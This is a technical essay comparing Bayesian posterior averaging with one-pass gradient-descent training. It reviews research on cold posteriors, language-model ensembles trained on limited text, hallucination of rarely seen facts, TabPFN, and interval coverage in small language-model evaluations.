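−Σ p̄(y | x) log Q(y | x),

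where the sum runs over the possible outputs and p̄(y | x) is the probability of y averaged over the posterior. A sum of this form is smallest when Q equals p̄. The best forecast is therefore the posterior predictive distribution, which machine-learning researchers call the *Bayesian model average*.

For example, after nine successes in ten trials, the posterior mean under a uniform prior is 0.833. Forecasting that value gives an expected log loss of 0.451, while forecasting the observed frequency of 0.9 gives 0.472.

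George, Liang and Xu (2006), in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss*, credit the result to a 1975 paper by the statistician John Aitchison. Laurence Aitchison uses it to identify what Bayesian averaging optimizes, and then to ask whether a method that needs less computation optimizes it too. He does not use it to justify Bayesian inference, which would be circular because the expected loss already relies on the posterior.

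The method that needs less computation is *gradient descent*, the standard way to train a network. It takes a small batch of examples, works out the gradient (how the batch's loss would change with each weight), and moves the weights a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss. If the batch is a fresh sample from the true process, its loss and gradient are noisy but unbiased estimates of the true loss and its gradient, meaning they are correct on average. Aitchison concludes that when data are abundant and training uses each example once, there is no good reason to expect Bayesian inference to reduce overfitting or improve calibration.

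Bengio (2012) had already made the central observation in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, which derived the same unbiased gradient and pointed out that a learner with a stream of non-repeating examples directly optimizes its performance on new data. Aitchison added the comparison with the Bayesian average.

### Why repeating data breaks the proof

The proof requires each new example to be independent of the current weights, given θ*. For independent data, this holds during the first pass because the weights depend only on earlier examples, but it fails during a second pass because the weights already depend on the next example.

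A simple model shows the effect. Suppose readings have variance 1 around an unknown mean μ, and the model has a single weight w, its estimate of μ. After one pass through ten readings, let w be their average. The squared distance from w to a new reading is 1.1 on average, but to one of the same ten readings it is only 0.9. The error measured on a second pass would therefore understate the error on new readings. The gradients over the ten old readings would also sum to zero, as if w equaled μ, although w typically misses μ by about 0.3.

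Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, tested the idea by training two versions of a language model with 45 million parameters. One trained on 45 million tokens ten times, and the other on 450 million tokens once, with the same number of updates. The one-pass version did not overfit, and it matched the other's best test loss after 20,000 updates instead of 65,000. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to discourage memorizing, only slowed its training. The experiment supports the claim about overfitting, but the one-pass version also had ten times as much distinct text, so not all of its advantage came from avoiding repetition.

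Komatsuzaki also found that the one-pass test loss followed a power law for much of training, falling by about 4.5% each time the number of updates doubled. A model can therefore show no overfitting and still have a loss well above the lowest it could reach.

### Unbiased steps and the distance to the minimum

Aitchison writes that gradient descent with "sufficiently small learning rates" will find at least a local optimum of the true loss. The learning rate sets the size of each step. Smaller steps mean that more steps are needed, however, and one-pass training cannot take more steps than there are examples.

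In the one-weight model, each reading y changes the weight by

new w = old w + step size × (y − old w).

Suppose the true mean is 3, the weight starts at 0, and there are 1,000 readings. Every step is unbiased whatever its size, but with a step size of 0.001, the weight will on average have reached only 1.9 after all 1,000. A constant step size of 0.01 brings the weight close to 3 by then, but it keeps fluctuating with the latest readings. However many readings arrive, it is never a more accurate estimate than the average of 199 of them.

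A better plan is to let the step size fall as 1/t, where t counts the readings. The first step moves the weight all the way to the first reading, the second moves it halfway to the second, and so on. After t readings the weight is

wₜ = ((t − 1)wₜ₋₁ + yₜ)/t,

which is simply the average of the readings so far. After N readings it is the sample mean, whose variance around μ is 1/N. Repeated passes that minimized the training loss completely would end at the same sample mean. In this model, one pass gives an honest running score on each new reading, but the final estimate is no more accurate than the one that repeated training would produce.

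More general results agree. *On-line Learning for Very Large Datasets* (Bottou and LeCun, 2005) showed that a well-designed one-pass method approaches the lowest expected loss as fast as any method that can revisit its data. It is limited mainly by the informative examples it has not yet seen. *Competing with the Empirical Risk Minimizer in a Single Pass* (Frostig, Ge and colleagues, 2014) gave a one-pass algorithm for regression and similar problems. As N grows, its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by about σ²/N, where σ² here depends on the noise in the problem. Minimizing the training loss over the whole dataset leaves the same excess, which shrinks with more data but is never zero for a finite dataset. The proof assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which is generally not true of neural networks.

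Aitchison's argument therefore shows that one-pass training and Bayesian averaging have the same target, but not that they get equally close to it with the data available. For a given dataset, the Bayesian average has the lowest expected loss if its prior and model are right, so whether averaging is needed also depends on how much higher the expected loss of the single best estimate is.

### How much averaging gains

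The one-weight model gives an exact answer. The plug-in prediction is a normal distribution centred on the sample mean with variance 1. Its expected log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by half the expected squared error of the sample mean, or

1/(2N).

With a flat prior, the posterior for μ is normal with variance 1/N. Averaging over it gives a forecast with the same centre but variance 1 + 1/N. Its expected excess loss is

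½ log(1 + 1/N),

a formula that Mukherjee and Johnstone (2012), in *On the within-family Kullback-Leibler risk in Gaussian Predictive models*, give in a more general form. The logarithm is natural.

| Readings | Excess loss, plug-in | Excess loss, averaging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.0500 | 0.0477 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 0.00500 | 0.00498 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00050 | 0.00000025 |

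After one reading, the plug-in forecast typically gives the next reading about 61% of the probability density that the true distribution would, and the averaged forecast gives it about 71%. After 1,000 readings, nobody could detect the difference in practice. After N readings, the difference in loss between the two forecasts shrinks as 1/(4N²), much faster than the excess loss of either forecast.

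The derivation also has a gap, because training can reproduce the Bayesian average only if the model is flexible enough to express it. In this example, every setting of w gives a forecast with variance 1, so none can match the averaged forecast's variance of 1 + 1/N. Assuming enough flexibility is reasonable for a large network, but not for most models in applied statistics.

With a flat prior, averaging beats the plug-in forecast whatever the true mean μ is. With other priors, it can do better or worse depending on μ. After one reading, a normal prior centred on zero with variance 1 gives an excess loss of 0.12 if μ is 0 and 0.87 if μ is 3, compared with 0.5 for the plug-in forecast in both cases. If μ is drawn from that prior, the excess loss averages 0.20. After 1,000 readings the choice hardly matters, since the excess loss under this prior is only 0.000503 even if μ is 3.

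The posterior is still useful after 1,000 readings. Suppose the readings measure patients' responses to a drug, on a scale where zero means no change, and average 0.05. Both forecasts give a 52% probability that the next patient's response will be above zero. The researchers probably care more about whether the drug works on average. The posterior gives a 95% probability that the mean response is between −0.01 and 0.11, and a 94% probability that it is above zero. The plug-in forecast gives no such probabilities. Aitchison's paper ends with a similar exception for science and statistics, where "understanding our uncertainty conditioned on finite data is precisely the point".

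One-pass training can retain that uncertainty. Ollivier (2017), in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter*, proved that one-pass training is identical to an extended Kalman filter when it rescales each gradient by the Fisher information and uses step sizes of 1/(t + 1). The filter, which engineers use to track spacecraft and vehicles from noisy measurements, updates an estimate and its approximate posterior variance together. In the one-weight model with a standard normal prior, the step size equals the posterior variance. This approach is hard to apply to large networks because a full table of variances and covariances for a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries.

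### Where the normal example misleads

Aslan (2006), in *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities*, shows that for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters p and n observations, the excess loss of both plug-in and Bayesian forecasts begins with the term p/(2n). Their excess losses differ only by terms of order 1/n², as long as the prior is smooth and positive.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that the two forecasts converge whenever the posterior concentrates around one value, even if the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, they converge to the same wrong forecast, and neither is calibrated. McLatchie and colleagues regard the convergence as formal support for the common belief among statisticians that uncertainty about parameters matters less for predictive accuracy than uncertainty about the data and the model.

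They also warn against making the plug-in forecast a default, because it can fail badly in small samples. If a procedure's true success rate is 0.9, ten trials will all succeed 35% of the time. The plug-in forecast then gives failure zero probability, so its log loss is infinite if a failure occurs. Strictly, its expected loss is infinite at every sample size, because an unbroken run of successes is always possible, but by 1,000 trials such a run is so improbable that this hardly matters. In McLatchie and colleagues' simulations of success rates, the choice between forecasts could still matter with 100 observations.

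A large dataset can also leave few observations for each parameter, and then the gap between the plug-in forecast and Bayesian averaging does not close. In a linear regression with 500,000 unknown coefficients, a million observations, and independent normal inputs and noise, the excess loss is about 0.5 for the plug-in forecast and 0.35 for flat-prior averaging, the same as in the one-weight model after a single reading. A Kalman filter would compute the plug-in estimate exactly while using each observation only once, but the resulting plug-in forecast would still have an excess loss of about 0.5.

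The excess loss of a language model can't be estimated by applying this example to its billions of parameters. Many different settings of a network's weights give the same forecasts, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how much the data have to determine. McLatchie and colleagues note that Bayesian neural networks never meet the assumptions of their theorem. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether averaging improves a trained network.

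### Dependent data and changed conditions

The proof treats training examples as independent draws from one fixed process. Bengio warned that successive examples in real data streams tend to resemble one another, so they are not independent. Shuffling the examples helps with their order but does not remove copies. Komatsuzaki points out that training for ten epochs is roughly equivalent to training for one epoch on a shuffled dataset that contains every example ten times. A single pass through web text with many copied pages therefore repeats some of the text.

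The "true loss" is also the loss on more text of the same kind as the training data. If users ask different kinds of questions, a gradient that is unbiased for the training distribution is biased for theirs. In the one-weight model with 1,000 readings, if the mean later moves by half a standard deviation, the loss of both forecasts rises by about 0.125, which is 250 times the loss from not knowing the original mean exactly. Averaging over the posterior does not protect against this shift, because the old data contain no information about it.

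### Facts that appear only once

Even a huge corpus of independent examples can contain very little information about a particular fact. A person's birthday might appear only once, in an obituary, and be impossible to infer from the rest of the text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that this limits models that predict text well. For arbitrary facts of this kind, a calibrated model will generate falsehoods at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data.

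The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who found a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20% of the observations in a sample are of things seen only once, then roughly 20% of further observations will be of things not in the sample. If a person's birthday was never in the training data, a model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the year, and any date it gives will be wrong 364 times in 365.

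Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Let s be the *singleton rate*, the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. For birthdays, with 364 wrong answers to each question, their theorem guarantees with at least 99% probability that

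error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, which ordinary training on text tends to keep small. If s is 20% and N is a billion examples, the error rate is at least about 19% minus δ. If N is a million, the third term is 12 percentage points, so the guarantee is much weaker.

The theorem applies to any algorithm that learns from the N examples, including exact Bayesian inference. Averaging over a posterior would also spread the probability for an unseen birthday over the year, and would be just as wrong if forced to name a date. Rare facts are therefore a good objection to the idea that abundant data leave little uncertainty, but not to Aitchison's claim that averaging would add little to prediction. Finding another source or admitting ignorance does help with an unseen birthday. Kalai and colleagues stress that a model can avoid such errors by answering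 "I don't know", but that it then no longer matches the text it was trained on.

A model's overall calibration score may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on rare facts. Aitchison cites a graph showing that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, was well calibrated after its initial training on text. Kalai and colleagues reprint the graph and note that it covers multiple-choice questions with the answers A, B, C and D. A model can be well calibrated on such questions and still often invent birthdays, since a model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated.

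In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between rare facts and errors. They trained simple models on 10,000 film records at a time, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The models generated each item based only on the one before it. As the share of training records seen exactly once rose from zero to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about zero to about 50%. These models are far simpler than modern language models, and they can produce false records just by combining parts of true ones. But Miao and Kearns found the same tendency when they fine-tuned language models on invented biographies.

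They then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about those examples. This cut the rate of false statements by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. The proof that training follows the true log loss does not hold when examples are repeated, but the repetition reduced the errors that users would notice. To minimize log loss, a model must match the whole distribution of text, including facts it has barely seen. Someone who wants only true statements may prefer a model that keeps to what it has seen often.

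## Experiments with Bayesian neural networks

To test whether averaging improves a trained network, researchers draw a sample of weight settings from an approximate posterior, since they cannot average over every possible setting. They then average the resulting networks' forecasts and score the average on test data. A simpler substitute is a *deep ensemble*, in which researchers train the same network several times from different random starting points and average the forecasts.

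### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that on two standard tasks, averaging over the posterior gave worse predictions than a single network trained by gradient descent. The first task was sorting small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images), where the single network was right 92.2% of the time. The second was telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones (IMDB, with 20,000 training reviews).

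The averages improved when the researchers sharpened the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and at T = 1/10 each observation counts as if it had occurred ten times. After nine successes in ten trials with a uniform prior, a temperature of 1/10 would treat the data as 90 successes in 100, and the 95% interval would shrink from 0.59–0.98 to 0.83–0.94. Bayes' theorem does not justify this. Yet the photograph classifier did much better at temperatures below 1/10, and even at 1/10,000 it still beat the single network. The review classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called such posteriors "cold" and found that several earlier papers had used them, sometimes by accident.

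They looked for the cause in the sampling method, the prior and the likelihood. The sampling method seemed sound. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, it agreed with a slower, more exact method, and T = 1 gave the best predictions, as theory requires.

The prior gave every weight a normal distribution with variance 1. A typical network drawn at random from this prior put nearly all the photographs into the same few classes, so the prior contained a strong, unintended assumption. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the problem.

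When Wenzel and colleagues cut the training sets, the single network's log loss on the photographs rose steeply, while the posterior average got only somewhat worse. This is the expected result if averaging matters most when data are scarce. On the film reviews, however, the posterior average deteriorated faster than the single network. With fewer data the prior has more influence, which helps only if the prior is reasonable.

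Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, offered another explanation. The usual Bayesian neural networks allow for many wrong or ambiguous labels, but the labels in academic datasets such as CIFAR are mostly correct, so relabeling the same photographs would provide little new information. On this account, a cold posterior partly corrects a model that overstates the noise in the labels.

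### Sampling at any cost

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tried to sample the posterior as accurately as possible, however much computation that took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior and records its position at intervals. On CIFAR-10, each recorded position took 70,248 steps, and each step used all 40,960 training images. They spread the work over 512 specialized chips and used as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

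At a temperature of 1, the average of 720 sampled networks had better accuracy and log loss than a single network or an ensemble of 50. The same was true on a version of the photograph task with 100 classes. On the film reviews, posterior averaging also beat the ensemble, and T = 1 was the best temperature tested. Posterior averaging did as well as or better than the alternatives on most of five small regression problems.

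Izmailov and colleagues traced the cold-posterior effect in the earlier study mainly to *data augmentation*, which means flipping and shifting training images to make more of them. Augmentation is hard to represent in a likelihood because a flipped photograph is not an independent observation. When they ran the earlier study's code without augmentation, the effect disappeared.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the review classifier of Wenzel and colleagues used no such techniques and still predicted best with a cold posterior. The two studies used different sampling methods and different prior variances (1 and 1/40) on that task, so it is unclear which difference mattered. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also cites work in which the effect persisted under a likelihood designed to account for data augmentation. Still, after the 2021 study one can no longer say in general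 that accurate Bayesian averaging makes networks predict badly.

The carefully sampled posterior did much worse on altered photographs. The researchers applied 16 kinds of corruption to the test images at five intensities. The posterior gave the least robust forecasts of all the methods they compared, and a single ordinary network beat it at high intensities. Lowering the temperature helped considerably. People often recommend Bayesian networks for inputs that differ from the training data, but clean photographs contain no information about the corruption.

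The averaged network was slightly better than an ensemble at another task, detecting photographs from a different collection. Given a familiar image and one of a house number, the averaged network was more confident about the familiar one 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. A method designed for this task scored 99%.

These results are consistent with Aitchison's argument about one-pass training, because the networks were trained repeatedly on the same few tens of thousands of examples. They suggest that averaging can help a network when the dataset is limited, if there is enough compute to do it.

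### Language models with a fixed amount of text

Since 2025, researchers have asked the same question about language models, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), each year the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%, while the computation spent on training grows fourfold. To simulate a future shortage of text, they limited themselves to 200 million training tokens but set no limit on computation.

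Repeating the text helped at first, but after too many passes the loss on new text rose. Making the network larger eventually had the same effect. The researchers then tuned *weight decay*, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. The best setting for their largest networks was more than 30 times the usual one. With weight decay tuned, the loss kept falling as the networks grew, and ensembles lowered it further.

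| Method, with 200 million tokens | Log loss per token |
|---|---|
| Repeated text with standard settings | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, as the network grows without limit | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter networks, as their number grows without limit | 3.27 |
| Ensemble, as both the networks and their number grow without limit | 3.17 |

A loss of 3.75 means that the network typically gives the correct next token a probability of 2.4%, and a loss of 3.17 means 4.2%. The last three figures are extrapolated from fitted curves, but the advantage of ensembles does not depend on the extrapolation, because three of the smaller networks together beat the 3.43 limit for a single network. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each. They estimate that the standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to match it.

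Weight decay and larger networks produced 0.32 of the total improvement of 0.58, before any averaging. Weight decay acts roughly like a normal prior centred on zero, and a single network trained with it is near the peak of the corresponding posterior. Both a stronger prior and averaging seem to help when text is scarce.

However, an ensemble differs from a posterior average. Its members differ only in their random starting points and the order in which they see the data, and they are weighted equally. Kim and colleagues also averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, while a Bayesian would average the probabilities themselves. Izmailov and colleagues found that an ensemble's forecasts were about as close to those from their long sampling runs as a common approximate sampling method's were. Results from ensembles are therefore good evidence about averaging but only indirect evidence about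 Bayesian inference.

The final model does not have to be an ensemble either. Kim and colleagues used eight networks with a combined loss of 3.32 to generate text, then trained one new network, the same size as each of the eight, on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for a network of that size trained only on the original text with well-tuned weight decay. The new network kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. This fits the earlier point that one sufficiently flexible network can express an averaged forecast, although here it had to learn that forecast from an ensemble.

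Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Its average score on three mathematics tests was 30.6% with the usual settings, 35.8% with smaller batches and repeated passes, and 40.6% when they combined eight such models. A model trained with the usual settings on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection scored 39.2%. This larger run did not use smaller batches or repeated passes, so comparing it with the ensemble overstates the benefit of averaging. The gain from 35.8% to 40.6% is a fairer measure of that benefit.

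The benefit should shrink with more text. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted curves to the results. For all the methods, the avoidable part of the loss fell roughly as the amount of text to the power −0.23 or −0.24, and the total loss approached a similar limit. If the limits are equal, the gap between the best and the standard method halves each time the amount of text grows about 19-fold. That is much slower than in the one-weight model, where a 19-fold increase in data cuts the advantage of averaging by a factor of about 360. However, the fitted curves are noisy, and the gap includes the effect of weight decay and larger networks.

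### When an ensemble is worth its cost

A company with limited computing power has to choose between training several networks and training one for longer. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, trained networks on 25 to 400 million tokens to find out when the first choice is better. By their rule of thumb, an ensemble of at least two becomes worthwhile once the number of arithmetic operations exceeds about

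14,000 × U¹·⁹,

where U is the number of distinct tokens. Below this, a larger network or more passes through the text is a better use of the computation.

Training a network with N parameters for one pass over U tokens takes about 6UN operations. A common recipe uses 20 tokens per parameter, which makes this 0.3U² operations. With 100 million tokens, the threshold for an ensemble is about 7,400 times that number. With ten trillion tokens, it would be about 2,300 times, if the rule still held so far beyond the range on which Baron and colleagues fitted it. A company with only enough compute to train on its text once should not spend any of it on averaging. This agrees with Aitchison's conclusion, but the reason here is limited compute, which plays no part in his proof.

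Above the threshold, the gain is clear. With 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe with fixed settings and no ensembles reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations, and more computation made it worse. Baron and colleagues used ten times as many operations and brought the loss below 3.20.

More elaborate averages do even better. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) also used 100 million tokens, with a network of 1.8 billion parameters. Eight independently trained networks, each with 32 passes through the text, had a combined loss of 3.048. With the same total of 256 passes, the researchers then saved 128 versions of the network from two long training runs, training most versions partly to imitate the previous one. They weighted the versions by how well the combination predicted held-out text. This combination had a loss of 3.003. Average accuracy on three tests of reading and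 reasoning rose from 64.4% to 65.7%, but each test had a standard error of about one percentage point, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

Whether large companies will soon need such methods depends on how many times they train on the same text. In June 2026, Mandal and colleagues wrote that training for several passes was "becoming the standard", but in October, Baron and colleagues wrote that one pass was still typical for large language models. The papers share three authors, so they don't represent opposing groups. Both remarks were made in passing and are weak evidence of what companies do.

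Repeating the training text a few times would make little difference. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which up to about four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text, and further passes kept giving useful gains until about 16. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) draws on the same experiments and notes that ensembles and strong regularization keep helping after ordinary training has begun to overfit. A company that trains on its text two or three times is therefore still close to the conditions of Aitchison's argument. The experiments in which ensembles helped most used many more passes over far less text than the largest models are trained on.

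### Networks trained to make Bayesian forecasts

Some of the best current methods for small tables of data get Bayesian forecasts in a different way. The main example is TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. Its developers wrote a program that generates artificial tables with many kinds of relationship between the columns. They trained one network on about 100 million of these tables to predict hidden entries in one column of each table. The trained network can then fill in missing entries in a column of a real table without further training.

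The ten-trial example shows why this is Bayesian. Suppose a computer repeatedly draws a success rate from the uniform prior, simulates eleven trials, and trains a network to predict the eleventh from the first ten. Among the simulations with nine successes in the first ten trials, the eleventh succeeds 10/12 of the time. A network that minimizes its log loss will therefore learn to answer 0.833, which is the posterior predictive probability, without anyone calculating a posterior.

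The computer can always simulate a new data table, so the network never needs to train on the same one twice. Aitchison's reasoning about fresh data then applies to the simulated tables, and the result is a Bayesian forecast for a small real table. The program that generates the simulated tables serves as the prior.

Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, on 57 real datasets with at most 10,000 rows. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. After up to four hours of tuning for each method, TabPFN averaged 0.952 on classification and CatBoost 0.822. On regression, TabPFN averaged 0.968 and CatBoost 0.875.

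The first version of TabPFN could handle about 1,000 rows. The current version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), handles a million and outperforms all other models on the standard TabArena benchmark. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) counts TabPFN and a similar network, TabICL, as the current frontier for tabular data. The lead may not extend to every field, since *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) found no such advantage in a comparison on medical data.

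These results do not show how much of the success comes from averaging, because TabPFN also differs from methods based on decision trees in its architecture, its prior and the enormous amount of computation done before the user's data arrive. A comparison with *Gaussian processes*, a Bayesian method that puts a prior directly on the curve relating inputs to output, is more informative about the prior. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN and Gaussian processes on mathematical functions with known answers. In the table, "error" is the typical forecast error relative to the spread of the outputs. "Interval score" is the average width of the 95% intervals plus a penalty when an interval misses the true value. Lower is better for both.

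| Test function | Training points | Error, Gaussian process | Error, TabPFN | Interval score, Gaussian process | Interval score, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank, 10 inputs | 100 | 0.011 | 0.512 | 0.11 | 2.46 |
| Griewank, 10 inputs | 400 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Rosenbrock, 10 inputs | 100 | 0.459 | 0.379 | 2.21 | 2.08 |
| Rosenbrock, 10 inputs | 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
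| Buckling, 4 inputs | 40 | 0.174 | 0.419 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| Buckling, 4 inputs | 160 | 0.016 | 0.097 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The Gaussian process assumes a smooth curve. This assumption suits the Griewank function so well that the Gaussian process had a smaller error with 100 points than TabPFN had with 400. On the Rosenbrock function TabPFN did better, and its advantage grew with more data. Both methods are Bayesian, so much of the difference comes from how well each prior suits the function. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about TabPFN's calibration, which is reliable only if the artificial tables it was trained on resemble the real one.

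On the buckling problem with 40 points, the Gaussian process made smaller errors than TabPFN but had much worse intervals. Its intervals averaged only 0.044 wide, while its typical error was 0.174, so they often missed the true value. An engineer who compared only the errors would have chosen the method with badly overconfident intervals.

*TabCUQ* (2026) explains that TabPFN forecasts outcomes without constructing a posterior for any parameter. A doctor could use it to forecast whether a patient will recover, but it would not directly give a credible interval for a drug's average effect. One might try to get one by simulating many more patients, as Fong and colleagues do. This requires the network's successive forecasts to be consistent with one another, which its training encourages but does not guarantee.

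### Better forecasts from a worse posterior

Most of these experiments evaluate a method by its forecasts, often using *test log-likelihood*, the log loss on new data with the sign reversed. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) show in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* that a method can improve this score while approximating the posterior less accurately.

In one of their examples, an analyst wants to know whether an outcome y depends on a measurement x. The researchers generated 100 pairs by drawing x from a standard normal distribution and adding noise to it to get y, so the true slope is 1. The noise variance, 1 + log(1 + eˣ), increases with x. The analyst fits a straight line but wrongly assumes that the variance is always 1. With standard normal priors on the slope and intercept, the exact posterior gives a 95% interval of 0.63 to 1.07 for the slope, so y clearly rises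 with x.

The researchers then made a series of approximate posteriors, each wider than the last, and scored them on 10,000 new pairs. The widest had the best test log-likelihood. Its 95% interval for the slope was −0.29 to 1.99, which would leave the analyst unsure whether y rises with x.

The reason lies in the variance of the forecasts. If the approximate posterior gives the slope and intercept the same variance s², and treats them as independent, the forecast variance at x is

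1 + s²(1 + x²).

The widest interval implies that s² is about 0.34.

| | True variance of y | Forecast variance, exact posterior | Forecast variance, best-scoring approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At x = 0 | 1.69 | 1.01 | 1.34 |
| At x = 1 | 2.31 | 1.02 | 1.68 |

The model leaves out some of the scatter, and exaggerating the uncertainty about the line makes up for part of the missing scatter. This improves the forecasts but makes the interval for the slope five times as wide as the exact posterior's. The exact posterior's interval is slightly too narrow because the model is wrong. The sandwich formula would give an interval of about 0.57 to 1.13, which is far closer to the exact posterior's interval than to the best-scoring one.

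Approximations can score better than the exact posterior even when the model is correct. In another example, Deshpande and colleagues drew ten points from the same model that the analyst used, and some approximations still had better scores. The true slope and intercept were among the most extreme 2.5% of values under the prior. When the prior makes the true values this improbable, a Bayesian forecast can score worse than an alternative, as it did in the one-weight model.

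Widening the posterior improved the forecasts in the first example because the model assumed too little noise. If Adlam and colleagues are right, the photograph classifier improved with a narrower posterior because its model assumed too much noise. The cold-posterior results are therefore a reason to doubt the model, but they do not show that a colder posterior accurately describes the uncertainty left by the data. An accurate description matters a great deal for the slope in a scientific study, but hardly at all for a photograph classifier, because nobody needs an interval for one of its weights. When the goal is the posterior itself, Deshpande and colleagues suggest checking an approximation against long sampling runs, against models whose exact posterior is known, or on simulated datasets with known parameter values.

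## Simulation studies of small samples

In a simulation study, the researcher chooses the true value of an unknown quantity, generates many datasets from it, computes an interval from each, and counts how many intervals contain that value. Researchers can't do this with real patients because they don't know the treatment's true success rate. The proportion of intervals that contain the true value is an estimate of coverage. These studies therefore judge Bayesian methods by a frequentist standard, since confidence intervals are designed to achieve a stated coverage but credible intervals are not.

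### Language-model tests with 3 to 100 questions

Laurence Aitchison, who argued that prediction from abundant data does not need Bayes, recommends Bayesian intervals for small tests of language models. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT). Under this theorem, the average of a large sample is approximately normally distributed, but many tests of advanced models have small samples because good questions are expensive. AIME, a mathematics contest used as a test, has 15 questions. FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

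A model's true accuracy θ is the share it would get right of all questions of the same kind. If it gets a share θ̂ of N questions right, the usual 95% interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/N).

A perfect score gives an interval of zero width, as happened with the twelve patients who all recovered. On a 20-question test, some real models had zero-width intervals, and others had intervals that extended past 100%.

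Two older frequentist methods avoid both faults. The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, contains every θ that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from that θ. The usual formula calculates it from θ̂ instead. After ten right answers in ten, for example, the Wilson interval includes 0.8, because the standard error there is 0.126 and a perfect score is only 1.6 standard errors away. With y right answers in N, the interval's midpoint is (y + 1.92)/(N + 3.84), as if the analyst had added nearly two successes and two failures to the data. A Beta(2, 2) prior has a similar effect.

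The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, from 1934, excludes a value of θ only if, under that value, the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one, or of one at least as low, is below 2.5%. This guarantees at least 95% coverage for every θ but makes the intervals wider.

| Method | 95% interval, 9 right of 10 | 95% interval, 10 right of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.71 to 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
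| Wilson | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.55 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 1.00 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.59 to 0.98 | 0.72 to 1.00 |

To compare the methods, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each one they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They repeated the experiment five times, and the coverage figures changed by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

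The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time at every test size, and 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. For smaller tests, one can calculate the coverage exactly. When true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every possible score is equally likely, so half of three-question tests end in zero or three right answers, which give an interval with no width. Coverage is about 50% over all three-question tests and about 77% over all ten-question tests. The bootstrap also did badly, because resampling a perfect score produces only perfect scores. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals both had close to the stated coverage at all four sizes.

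### Drawing the true values from the analyst's own prior

The Bayesian intervals were certain to do well in this experiment, because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same uniform prior that the analysis used, and credible intervals are always calibrated on average over their prior. The simulation therefore could not have produced evidence against the Bayesian method, but it does confirm that the software works and show how badly the normal approximation fails.

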